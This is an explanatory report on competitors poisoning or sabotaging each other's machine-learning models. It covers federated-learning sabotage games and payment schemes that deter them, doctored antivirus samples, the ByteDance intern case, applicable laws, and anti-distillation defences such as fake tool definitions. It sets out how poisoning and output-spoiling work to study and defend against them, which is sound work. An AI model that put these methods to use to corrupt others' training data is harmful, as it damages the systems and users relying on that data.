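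A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own choice. Dorner and colleagues proved that this game has no equilibrium in which every firm's distortion is finite. As the distortion grows, the pool becomes useless and the rivals end up with the error they would have had alone.

All four firms have the same incentive to sabotage the pool. If $\lambda=2$ for each firm, honest pooling gives each a reward of $0.25-2\times0.25=-0.25$. If they all sabotage the pool until it is useless, each gets $1-2=-1$, so every firm is worse off even though each acted in its own interest. At $\lambda=1$ the four rewards always sum to zero, so the firms as a group lose nothing when the pool fails, but their customers get worse estimates.

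Firms might hesitate to send an obviously absurd value, so Dorner and colleagues also analysed a version with a cap on the noise. If firms can only add noise, each adds as much as the cap allows. In the taxi example, a cap of 16 leaves every firm with an error of 0.85, only slightly better than working alone. A cap of 1, the natural variance of an honest firm's average, reduces the error to 0.40. A server that can reject implausible values may therefore preserve much of the benefit of pooling even if every firm cheats.

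### Charging firms for unusual updates

Researchers who study worst-case attacks, such as Fang and colleagues in federated learning, assume an attacker who wants to do damage regardless of what it loses. The firms in this game weigh what they would gain from sabotage against what they would lose, so the server can change their behaviour by making them lose more from it.

Dorner and colleagues proposed charging each firm in proportion to the squared distance between its message $m_i$ and the average message $\bar m$. The server divides each firm's charge equally among the others, so firm $i$ pays on balance

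$$p_i=C\,\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert^2-\frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert m_j-\bar m\rVert^2$$

where $C$ sets the level of the charge. In the taxi example, noise with a variance of 16 increases the saboteur's expected squared distance from the average by $(3/4)^2\times16=9$. The noise also moves the average away from the honest firms, increasing each of their distances by $(1/4)^2\times16=1$. The saboteur therefore pays $9C$ more and receives $C$ more from the others, a net cost of $8C$. Its gain is 1.00, the increase in the error of rivals who trust the pool. Sabotage breaks even at $C=1/8$, and above that the saboteur loses. More noise doesn't help, because the gain and the charge grow in the same proportion.

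For $N$ firms the threshold is $1/((N-1)^2-1)$, so a group of ten needs a charge of only 1/80. The charge can't work with two firms, because both are always equally far from their average and their payments cancel.

Honesty is a Nash equilibrium. When all firms are honest, they pay nothing on average and can rely fully on the pooled result. Joining is also worthwhile for any firm that cares enough about its own accuracy. With four firms, Dorner and colleagues' theorem guarantees this when $\lambda$ is above 4/9.

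The scheme requires everyone to value money and accuracy on the same scale. In practice, the server's operator would have to know roughly what a firm earns from a rival's mistakes, because a charge based on too low an estimate would leave sabotage profitable. A large enough group of colluding firms could also shift the average towards its own false messages and so reduce its charges. Honest firms with unusual customers might face large charges and might therefore stay out, although their data could be especially useful to the others.

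Dorner and colleagues also designed a version without money, in which the server returns a noisier result to firms that send suspicious messages. They later found an error in it while using a language model to translate the proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A firm that relies only on its own data loses nothing when the server's result gets noisier, so it can add unlimited noise to its messages. The corrected theorem applies only to firms that give the server's result at least a minimum weight.

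### Tests on handwriting and tweets

Training a neural network takes thousands of rounds of messages, compared with one for estimating an average. Dorner and colleagues proved that, in training over many rounds, a high enough charge keeps the noise below any chosen level. The proof requires a loss function with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have, so they also ran simulations.

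One simulation trained a network to recognise characters written by about 3,600 people. The other trained a small classifier to judge the sentiment of tweets. In each of 10,650 steps, three randomly chosen participants sent updates. A third of all participants were saboteurs who added noise to their updates, and the rest were honest. The saboteurs were rewarded for the final model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the right answers, minus their net charges. They gained nothing from having an accurate model, which made them harder to deter.

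| | Handwriting | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without noise | 86% | 68% |
| Noise level | 9 | 5 |
| Increase in loss from this noise | 0.042 | 0.079 |
| Charge constant $C$ used to measure honest participants' payments | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Net payment that 90% of honest participants stayed below | 0.006 | 0.034 |

When charges were high enough, adding almost no noise was the most profitable choice in both simulations. On the handwriting task, a quarter of the charge in the table was enough to make noise at level 9 unprofitable. Honest participants paid little on that task, but on the tweets a tenth of them paid at least 0.034, more than two-fifths of the harm the noise did. A firm might reasonably object to paying that much because its data happened to be unusual.

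Dorner and colleagues also replaced the average with the median on the handwriting task. This reduced the effect of a given amount of noise, but saboteurs could do as much damage as before by adding more noise. The charge still deterred them. All these tests used random noise, so they don't show how well the charge works against updates designed to do more harm for their size, like those of Fang and colleagues.

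### When withholding data is enough

A firm that wants its rivals to have worse models may not need to sabotage anything. Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024), in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, studied a duopoly, a market with two sellers, in which both sell a model's predictions. Customers all prefer the better model but differ in how much they will pay for quality. If the leader's model has quality $q_h$ and the other firm's has quality $q_l$, and both set their most profitable prices, their revenues are

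$$U_h=\frac{4q_h^2(q_h-q_l)}{(4q_h-q_l)^2},\qquad U_l=\frac{q_lq_h(q_h-q_l)}{(4q_h-q_l)^2}$$

Suppose the qualities are 0.9 and 0.6. The formulas give revenues of 0.108 for the leader and 0.018 for the weaker firm. If the leader shares its data and the weaker firm's quality rises to 0.8, the leader's revenue falls to 0.041 and the weaker firm's to 0.009. Both lose because customers see less difference between the products, which forces prices down. If the firms share everything and end up with equally good models, they undercut each other until both revenues are zero.

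The leader therefore has a reason to withhold its data. If only the weaker firm shares, the leader's model improves and both firms earn more. Werner and colleagues also designed a scheme in which the leader shares only as much data as it can without losing revenue, and its own model keeps improving.

They assumed that the firms exchange information honestly and that models never get worse, which rules out sabotage, but their revenue formulas can still show who would gain from it. If the leader sabotaged the weaker firm's model, reducing its quality from 0.6 to 0.3, the leader's revenue would rise from 0.108 to 0.179. If the weaker firm instead reduced the leader's quality from 0.9 to 0.8, its revenue would fall from 0.018 to 0.014, because the two products would become more alike. To gain, the weaker firm would have to damage the leader's model enough to overtake it. If it reduced the leader's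 quality to 0.3, for example, it would earn 0.098.

This differs from the game of Dorner and colleagues, in which any increase in a rival's error is a gain. However, the prediction depends on price competition, so it fits less well where the service is free, as with most search engines, and firms compete on quality alone.

*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) examines a market of that kind, in which a better model attracts more customers and makes each one more likely to buy. Firms send copies of their data to a trusted central body, which gives each of them data in return. A firm can declare less data than it has and still train on all of it, so its own model suffers little, but its rivals receive less.

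Colin-Mourre and colleagues proposed a contract that raises every firm's success rate with customers by the same percentage, so that no firm gains market share at another's expense. They proved that each firm then does best by declaring all its data, as long as extra data brings diminishing returns. They also simulated the contract with hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, where returns did not always diminish. Profits rose by 8% to 68%. A single firm could gain at most 0.038% by hiding data, and at most 1.4% if a second firm did the same. The analysis does not cover firms that send false data.

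### What a rival's error is worth

The value of $\lambda$ depends on the market. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, used a standard economic model in which better predictions lower a firm's costs, for example by keeping taxis out of traffic jams. When two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the first one's output is

$$q_1=\frac{2-\gamma-2c_1+\gamma c_2}{4-\gamma^2}$$

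and its profit is the square of its output. Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two firms' costs per unit, and $\gamma$ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated products to nearly 1 for almost identical ones.

A one-cent reduction in the firm's own costs has $2/\gamma$ times the effect of a one-cent increase in its rival's. If costs rise in proportion to a model's error, this ratio corresponds to $\lambda$. It is 4 for products with a similarity of 0.5 and approaches 2 for identical products. If the products are unrelated, the firm gains nothing by damaging its rival's model. When four firms sell nearly identical products, $\lambda$ is about 1.33, so each firm's own costs still matter more to it than its rivals' costs do.

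Tsoy and Konstantinov found that sharing data becomes more attractive as products become less similar and as the learning task gets harder. On an easy task, a firm's own data may already produce a nearly perfect model, so a rival's data adds little.

### If the saboteur also uses the damaged model

The saboteur in the taxi example escapes the damage by subtracting its noise. If it had to use the same estimate as everyone else, noise of variance $v$ would raise its own error and the others' by $v/16$ each. Its reward would change by

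$$(1-\lambda)\frac{v}{16}$$

Sabotage would then benefit the firm only if $\lambda$ were below 1, that is, if it cared more about its rivals' errors than about its own. In the market model of Tsoy and Konstantinov, $\lambda$ is always above 1, so a firm that couldn't escape the damage would have no reason to cause it.

In real training, a saboteur probably couldn't escape all the damage from its own noise. Once the noise is in the shared model, the honest firms compute their next updates from that model, so the saboteur would have to work out what they would have sent without the noise. In their many-round game, Dorner and colleagues let a firm correct only for the noise it added in the last round. The saboteur could instead train a separate model on its own data, but then it would lose much of the benefit of joining.

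Firms that use the shared model may still distort it in their own favour. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) studies participants who care only about their own accuracy but have different kinds of data. In one example, four participants train a model with a single parameter. Honest training gives a value of 1.25, but the first participant would prefer 0. It triples the size of its updates, which moves the result to about 0.94 and reduces its own loss from 1.56 to 0.88. The loss of the third participant, which would prefer 2, rises from 3.69 to 5.39, while the other two happen to benefit.

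The first participant in this example gains nothing from the third's loss, so a server operator who discovers exaggerated updates can't conclude that the sender wanted to hurt anyone. A charge on distorted updates can address both motives. Chakarov and colleagues found that a similar payment rule removed the incentive to exaggerate in three experiments with images and text.

### If sabotage is costly or traceable

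Economists who study contests usually assume that sabotage has a cost. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of this research, lists the effort of carrying it out, the cost of hiding it, and the punishment if someone detects it. The survey describes how John H. Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company, paid salesmen in the 1890s not to sell anything but to follow his rivals' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders. A firm that adds noise to an update it was going to send anyway has almost no such expense, although designing an attack that passes the server's checks takes skilled work. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) also gives the attacker a fixed cost, so an attack is unprofitable if its chance of success is low enough.

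The risk of being identified probably matters more. In the taxi example, if the rivals notice the noise and adjust their weights, the saboteur's gain is

$$g(v)=\frac{0.75\,v}{12+v}$$

This is 0.43 for noise with a variance of 16 and 0.70 for a variance of 160, but it never reaches 0.75, because the rivals can always fall back on their own data. The saboteur's possible losses have no such limit. Suppose $\lambda=2$ and the other firms exclude a saboteur they have identified. The next time they pool honest estimates, the excluded firm's reward is $0.33-2=-1.67$ instead of $-0.25$, a loss of 1.42. If the firms will pool their data just once more, a 53% chance of exclusion would deter any amount of noise, and a much smaller chance would be enough if they expect to pool many times.

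Larger distortions are easier to spot, so a firm that fears detection would also choose a moderate amount of noise rather than race towards infinite noise. Rivals who notice nothing and keep trusting the pool can suffer far more than 0.75, so sabotage is most profitable when it stays secret.

The number of competitors also matters. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, argued that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, because harming one rival also helps all the others. If ten equal firms share a market and one ruins a rival's model, it may win only a ninth of the customers who switch, but it bears all the cost and risk. This argument is weaker for a shared model, since one false update can hurt every other firm that uses it. But the same noise has less effect in a larger pool. Noise that raises the error of trusting rivals by 1.00 in a group of four raises it by only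 0.01 in a group of 40.

Field evidence on sabotage is scarce because people hide it. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2019), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents*, studied 511 online design contests in which about 75,000 people rated one another's entries 38 million times. They compared the ratings people gave in weeks when they were competing with the ratings they gave in weeks when they were not. Without the potentially strategic ratings, which include high ratings that people gave themselves, the winner would have been different in 12% of contests and in 25% of close ones.

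Sabotage was rare overall, but the strongest contestants often gave one another unfairly low ratings. Contrary to Konrad's prediction, sabotage was more common in larger contests. Giving a low rating took little effort, other contestants probably couldn't trace it, and a contestant could do it to many rivals. Doubling the gap between the prizes for winning and losing raised the probability of sabotage by 2.2 percentage points. These were individuals competing for design prizes, so the figures don't apply to companies that train models together. Those companies usually know their partners and have more to lose if a partner discovers sabotage.

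## Has a company ever poisoned a rival's model, and is it legal?

Nobody has publicly proved that a company poisoned a competitor's model. The best-known allegation, against the antivirus firm Kaspersky Lab, comes from two anonymous witnesses. The best-documented sabotage of AI training happened at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the accused was one of its own interns.

### How antivirus firms copied each other

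As the number of harmful programs soared in the 2000s, antivirus companies came to rely on each other to identify malicious files, Reuters reported in August 2015. They licensed each other's detection software, exchanged samples and sent suspicious files to VirusTotal, which shares them with the whole industry. This helped firms recognise new viruses sooner, but a firm could also copy its competitors' verdicts without analysing any files itself.

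Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company that had 400 million users by 2015, complained about such copying and set out to prove it. It told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious. In January 2010, a Kaspersky analyst told the press in Moscow that as many as 14 security companies had declared all ten dangerous within a week and a half. Accounts differ on the details. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) attributes the files to a German computer magazine. A statement by Kaspersky Lab (2015) puts their number at 20, possibly because the company reported only half of them as malicious.

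Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to antivirus testing laboratories and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them as malicious almost at once, and half of the products did so a week later, although Dr.Web had never flagged them. Some products had apparently misclassified the files and others then probably copied the mistake, so a false verdict could spread through the industry without any deliberate deception.

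### Doctored files at Microsoft, AVG and Avast

In March 2013, many Microsoft customers called to complain that the company's antivirus program had blocked their printer software. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's director of antimalware research, needed about six hours to find out why. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of a genuine printer file. Microsoft had classified the copy as malicious, and its program then quarantined the genuine file because the two looked similar. Over the next few months, Batchelder's team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad.

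Other companies had the same trouble. Avast found doctored network drivers in several language versions. AVG received such files in waves, usually four a year for about four years, ending in early 2013. In November 2012, Kaspersky's own product wrongly flagged files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the games platform Steam.

Leading antivirus firms met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the incidents and the motive, according to Kaspersky Lab, but nobody identified a culprit. Batchelder had told his staff not to look for one, because he cared more about fixing the weakness. Avast's chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. The total damage is hard to estimate, since antivirus products also produce false positives by accident, and companies catch many incidents after only a few customers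 have noticed.

### Why this counts as poisoning

Kaspersky's experiment and the doctored files both corrupted the labelled examples that antivirus firms used to derive their detection rules. In the experiment, the labels were false, so a firm that copied them learned ten wrong answers.

The doctored files did contain malicious code, so the label "malicious" was correct, as was the label "spam" on the emails that Nelson and colleagues used against SpamBayes. The harm came from the legitimate code in the rest of each file. Suppose a printer driver consists of 990 pieces of code, and an attacker adds 10 malicious ones. If an antivirus program picks one of the 1,000 pieces at random as the file's signature, there is a 99% chance that the piece also occurs in the genuine driver. If it does, the program will block that driver on every customer's computer. Real products choose their signatures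 more carefully, but Microsoft's still mistook the genuine printer file for its doctored copy.

None of this requires machine learning. An analyst who writes detection rules by hand can draw the same wrong conclusion from a doctored file as a neural network can. A product that recognises only exact copies of known files is safe from doctored files, but if it copies other firms' verdicts, it will still block a harmless file that one of them has mislabelled.

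The attacks were targeted rather than indiscriminate. Whoever made the files chose software that many customers needed, and the products' accuracy on other files may hardly have changed.

### The allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, two former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had secretly attacked its competitors in this way. They said its researchers spent weeks or months at a time studying how rival products detected viruses, then put bad code into common software and sent the result anonymously to VirusTotal. They said the campaign ran on and off for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. They also said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller competitors for copying and partly to gain market share.

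They also said that Kaspersky targeted Microsoft because many smaller firms followed Microsoft's verdicts. This would make economic sense, because a false verdict that many firms copy harms all of them at once. Konrad argued that sabotaging only one of many competitors rarely pays, because the others benefit too.

Kaspersky denied the allegation and called the sources "disgruntled ex-employees". It also said it didn't believe any antivirus company was behind the attacks, because such attacks would have hurt the whole industry.

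The evidence for the allegation is weak. Both witnesses were anonymous, although they said they belonged to the small group who knew about the operation. They declined to describe any particular attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. The peak years the witnesses gave match the dates of AVG's waves, but many people in the industry knew roughly when the attacks had happened. Kaspersky's defence is also inconclusive, because a company that was attacked could still have attacked others.

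Sharov also doubted the story. He pointed out that relations between Russia and the United States were worsening when the witnesses came forward, and argued that a firm that analyses every file itself can't be fooled this way. His opinion carries some weight because he led a competitor and had no obvious reason to defend Kaspersky. But his technical argument doesn't clear anyone, because someone did fool Microsoft, which had its own research team.

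### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted malicious code in ByteDance's AI training system. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for interfering with a research project's training tasks. It said that its commercial products and large models were unaffected, and that claims involving 8,000 graphics processors and losses in the tens of millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*).

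The next month, ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company alleged that he tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* noted that Chinese companies often sue employees, but rarely an intern and rarely for so much.

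Tian gave his side at length in a podcast in October 2026, after his start-up raised nearly $30 million. He said that another intern had been taking computing resources and stopping other people's programs, and that managers had not intervened. Several former colleagues then circulated a written reply, which three of them signed with their real names. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) compared the two versions in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

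| | Tian's account | Account of ByteDance or former colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About five times in roughly ten days | Four months |
| Method | A program, written with GPT's help, that stopped or froze another intern's jobs | Hidden changes to the code that loads data and to other parts of training |
| Motive | "Simple justice" against a colleague who halted other people's jobs | Discontent over resources, according to ByteDance |
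| Harm | One colleague's experiments | Two projects, and many engineers' time |

The main project affected was Goku, a model that generates video. The news outlet LatePost interviewed members of the team for *还原田柯宇事件* (2026), published on NetEase (网易). They said that in May 2024 training stopped two or three times a week, and the model's measured error fluctuated when it should have fallen steadily. By June, training failed every two or three hours. The same code could work one day and fail the next, and small tests ran normally while large ones crashed.

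More than a hundred people, including Tian, joined the chat group set up to find the fault. Engineers stress-tested the computers nearly ten times, for hours each time. They built a tool to remove faulty machines automatically, and it once removed the entire cluster. Some wondered whether a recent solar storm was to blame, while one expert suspected an undiscovered fault in Nvidia's technology.

According to the colleagues' document, team members happened to notice on July 30 that the code feeding training data to the model had been altered on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The next day they found many files in Tian's personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training.

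杨 (2026) reports in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* that Tian rejects the word "poisoning". He is right if he only stopped another intern's programs, because stopping a program delays training but doesn't change what the model learns. Tampering with the data a model receives would be poisoning in the usual sense, and tampering with how its updates are calculated would be a closely related attack.

No competing company is known to have been involved, but competition played a role. At least three ByteDance teams were racing to build a video model, and Goku shared its computers with Tian's main project, an image generator. Goku missed its target of a first video model by the end of May. Such a delay would have helped a competitor a lot, and on June 6 the rival company Kuaishou released its own video model, Kling.

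The trial court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's tort (wrongful harm) claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that Tian also had to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). Tian said the 500,000 yuan equalled his wages from three years as an intern plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so that sum may already include the forfeited wages. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in late October 2026. The company had asked for a private hearing.

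### Are such cases rare, or rarely discovered?

Security analysts often list competitors among the likely attackers. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls them an "increasingly relevant" group. It suggests that firms may damage rivals' models to bias their outputs or erode customers' trust, perhaps through contractors or data suppliers. But it names no company that has done so, and on this point it cites only three research papers and a company blog post.

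The primer then presents four prominent cases, none involving a competitor. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and a Russian-linked network spread false news stories. The other two were research demonstrations, one by Carlini and colleagues on web data and one in which researchers poisoned a model that calculates doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The poisoning changed the dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%.

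Surveys have found that companies worry about poisoning, but they provide little evidence of who does it. In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and more of them named poisoning than any other attack as the one that would hurt them most. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found some evidence of real attacks on systems in use. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and another team concluded that researchers often assume attackers know more about a system than they usually can. Surveys can only count attacks that victims noticed, and those victims may not know who was responsible.

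Sabotage could easily go unnoticed. At ByteDance, engineers with full access to the code and the machines searched for about three months before they realised that a person was responsible. A developer whose model turned out only a little worse than expected would have less reason to look. Even when a victim notices an attack, the public may never learn who carried it out. Antivirus firms found thousands of doctored files but did not trace the sender, and Microsoft chose not to investigate.

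There are also reasons to think sabotage between companies really is rare. A campaign like the one alleged against Kaspersky needs skilled staff, and any of them may talk to a journalist after leaving. A large company has more to lose from exposure than it is likely to gain from a rival's mistakes. Damaging a large language model's general performance takes an enormous amount of text.

How much the lack of proven cases tells us depends on how likely it is that someone would publicly prove who was behind a campaign. Suppose, as a rough assumption, that the chance was 10% for each campaign. The chance of no proven case would be $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, after 20 campaigns and about 0.5% after 50. A dozen secret campaigns would then be compatible with the record, but a hundred would not. If the chance of proof were only 1%, even a hundred campaigns would have about a 37% chance of producing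 no proven case.

Small-scale sabotage, such as the abuse of user feedback that Bursztein described, seems more common. It takes little skill and may need no accomplices.

### Which laws apply

Kaspersky told Reuters that the legality of inducing false positives in rivals' products was "at least questionable", and in its own statement called the practice "illegal". Most of the laws that could apply were not written with AI models in mind, and courts have had few chances to interpret them in such cases.

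| | Computer misuse | Unfair competition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who sends a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation | The Lanham Act covers false statements about products in advertising, and state laws cover some other unfair practices |
| European Union | A 2013 directive requires member states to punish serious interference with computer systems and data | National laws differ, and Germany's forbids deliberately obstructing a competitor |
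| China | Article 286 of the Criminal Law covers disrupting a computer system, or deleting, changing or adding data in it, with serious consequences | The Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids disrupting a competitor's online service by technical means and harming its reputation with false information |

Computer misuse laws apply most clearly to people who break in, but they can also apply to insiders who damage computers they are allowed to use. The US statute defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems, which could well cover making a model less accurate. In 2017, a US appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an IT manager who had deleted backups and disabled alerts before he resigned. Thomas argued that his job gave him full access to the system, but the court found that nobody had authorised him to damage it.

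China has sent an engineer to prison for destroying AI models. Red Star News reported the case, and IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) summarised it. The engineer, surnamed Wang, worked in the AI short-drama department of a Beijing company. The company had moved the department's files to a new computer cluster and told staff they were no longer allowed to use the old one. In September 2024, Wang logged in to the old cluster, entered a command to delete everything in the AI games department's folder, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before colleagues stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes of data, including several of the company's own models, and halted the department's projects.

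Wang deleted models and data on a cluster he had no right to use. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months and ordered him to pay the company about 204,000 yuan. He lost his appeal in June 2026. Article 286 reserves sentences of more than five years for "especially serious" consequences. The ByteDance case was instead a civil lawsuit, and 杨 describes Tian's conduct as a breach of contract that fell short of a crime. Tian says he was allowed into the other intern's program, and the two sides disagree about what he changed.

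An attacker who sends harmful material through an open channel may also break the law. In 2011, a US appeals court allowed the home builder Pulte Homes to sue a labour union that had flooded it with calls and emails. Anyone was free to contact the company, but the court held that sending so many messages could amount to intentional damage. By similar reasoning, someone who ruins a competitor's spam filter with dictionary emails might be liable, even though the filter's owner accepts mail from everyone.

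Chinese courts have gone further, and one case suggests that feeding false inputs to a system can be enough for a conviction. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the air intakes of pollution monitors to get better readings. They had not altered the monitors' software, but a court convicted them under Article 286. The Supreme People's Court later published the case as a guide for other judges.

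Unfair competition law can apply even without a break-in. Germany's ban on obstructing competitors could cover a firm that sends doctored files to a shared service so that a rival's product fails. China's ban on disrupting online services might apply too. The victim would still have to show who sent the files and why, which the antivirus firms never did.

A contract is often the simplest basis for a claim, as ByteDance's experience suggests. If an employer or the organiser of a federated learning project prohibits tampering in a contract, it has to prove only that someone broke the agreement. The members' contract in a federated project could also include a charge for unusual updates, like the one Dorner and colleagues proposed, and the organiser would then not have to prove bad intent. But contracts bind only the people who agree to them. Someone who uploads doctored files may break the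 sharing service's terms of use, though usually only the service can sue over that, not the competitor whose product failed.

### False data on a company's own website

When a company publishes false information on its own website, a rival fetches the page, often without asking, using a crawler, the program that collects web pages for training. The company doesn't enter the rival's computer or send anything to it. It normally has no contract with the rival and no general duty to publish only true information. In the United States, the Constitution also protects some false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that false statements lose protection just because they are false.

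The competitor's legal options depend on what the page contains. If the page falsely states that a competitor's product is dangerous, the competitor may be able to sue for false advertising or disparagement, whether people read the claim there or hear it from a chatbot. A page of wrong answers to chemistry questions doesn't mention the competitor and may never mislead a customer, so the competitor would have to rely on broader rules against unfair practices. It would probably also have to show that the company behind the page meant to damage the competitor's model.

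The fact that the victim fetched the page is not a complete defence. A website that secretly installs harmful software on visitors' computers is illegal even though the visitors chose to come. Someone who designed a page to plant a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues tested would probably commit a computer crime as soon as an AI agent ran their program. The case against text that only makes a model less accurate is much weaker.

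Any of these cases would be hard to prove. The developer would have to find the page among billions of others, show that it was in the training data, and show that it caused a measurable loss. Retraining a large model without the page would be the most direct test, but it could cost more than the damage. The publisher could also offer an innocent explanation, such as a mistake, a joke or a decoy meant to expose people who copy its content.

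An attacker who plants false statements on somebody else's website, such as in Wikipedia or a comment section, is more exposed. Doing so breaks most sites' rules, and the operators may keep records of who wrote what. They can delete the text and ban the author, but they have little reason to sue on behalf of an AI company. The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning, but it makes the makers of high-risk AI systems responsible for protecting them against such attacks where appropriate.

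## Can a company spoil copies of its model by poisoning its own outputs?

A rival can copy a company's chatbot by distillation, using it as the teacher for a student model. The company then supplies the rival's training data directly, whereas if it puts false pages on its website, it can only hope that the rival's crawler collects them. Anti-distillation means altering the chatbot's answers so that the student learns badly, much as Kaspersky gave false labels to antivirus firms that copied its verdicts.

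A company can poison an extremely large share of the data used to copy its model. An outsider would struggle to supply even 1% of a large language model's training data, but the company supplies every answer that the copier collects from it. However, it also sells the same answers to customers, who expect them to be good.

Most methods alter the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. A trace shows a student model how to solve a problem, so it is more useful for copying than the answer alone. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to protect traces besides keeping trade secrets: distilled models often lose the teacher's resistance to harmful requests, and the threat of copying encourages companies to hide reasoning that customers would like to read.

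### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said all three were after Claude's most distinctive skills, such as coding and using software tools.

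Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Each fraudulent account made about 670 exchanges on average, a number that a busy ordinary customer might also reach. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

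According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and it could use the grades to train its own model. Altering Claude's reasoning would do little to spoil this training, because the model learns from the grades and doesn't imitate Claude's text.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders can't check the attribution, and it includes no reply from the accused. DeepSeek had faced similar accusations in early 2025. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) say those were later rebutted, citing among other things a *Nature* paper by DeepSeek's own researchers. They also cite a September 2026 advisory in which three US agencies, including the FBI,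 accused China-based companies of large distillation campaigns.

Anthropic's post lists several responses, such as better detection and stricter checks on new accounts. The company also says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for copying "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers".

### The fake-tools switch in Claude Code

Five weeks later, at the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code, its AI coding assistant. The company withdrew the file, but many people had already copied it. They found a switch labelled as a measure against distillation. When the switch is on, the program asks Anthropic's servers to add fake tools to the model's instructions.

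A tool definition describes an action a model can take, such as opening a file or searching the web. Someone who records Claude Code's traffic to train a competing model would also record the fake definitions. The competing model might then learn to call tools that don't exist, which would make it a less reliable agent. A second feature replaced some of Claude's text with summaries so that a recording would contain less of its reasoning. The code limited this feature to Anthropic's own staff.

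The code shows that Anthropic had built the switch and could control when it was active. It doesn't show how many sessions ran with fake tools, whether any competitor trained on those sessions, or whether doing so would have harmed the competitor's model. Programmers who read the code thought a determined copier could easily avoid the measure.

### What a defence has to achieve

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, state the aim as two conditions:

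$$\text{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}})-\text{Acc}(S_{\text{altered}})>\delta$$

$$\text{Acc}(T)-\text{Acc}(T_{\text{altered}})\le\epsilon$$

Acc is the share of test questions a model answers correctly. The student $S_{\text{clean}}$ learned from the teacher's normal answers, and $S_{\text{altered}}$ learned from altered ones. $T$ and $T_{\text{altered}}$ are the teacher before and after the alteration. The company wants the student's loss of accuracy, $\delta$, to be large and the teacher's, $\epsilon$, to be small. If $\epsilon$ is negative, the alteration has to improve the teacher's accuracy.

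A defence can meet the first condition and still leave the copier better off. Suppose a student scores 30% before distillation, 70% after learning from normal answers and 45% after learning from altered ones. The defence lowers the student's score by 25 points, but the student still scores 15 points higher than it did before distillation. A company that wants to make copying pointless has to push the student's score below 30%.

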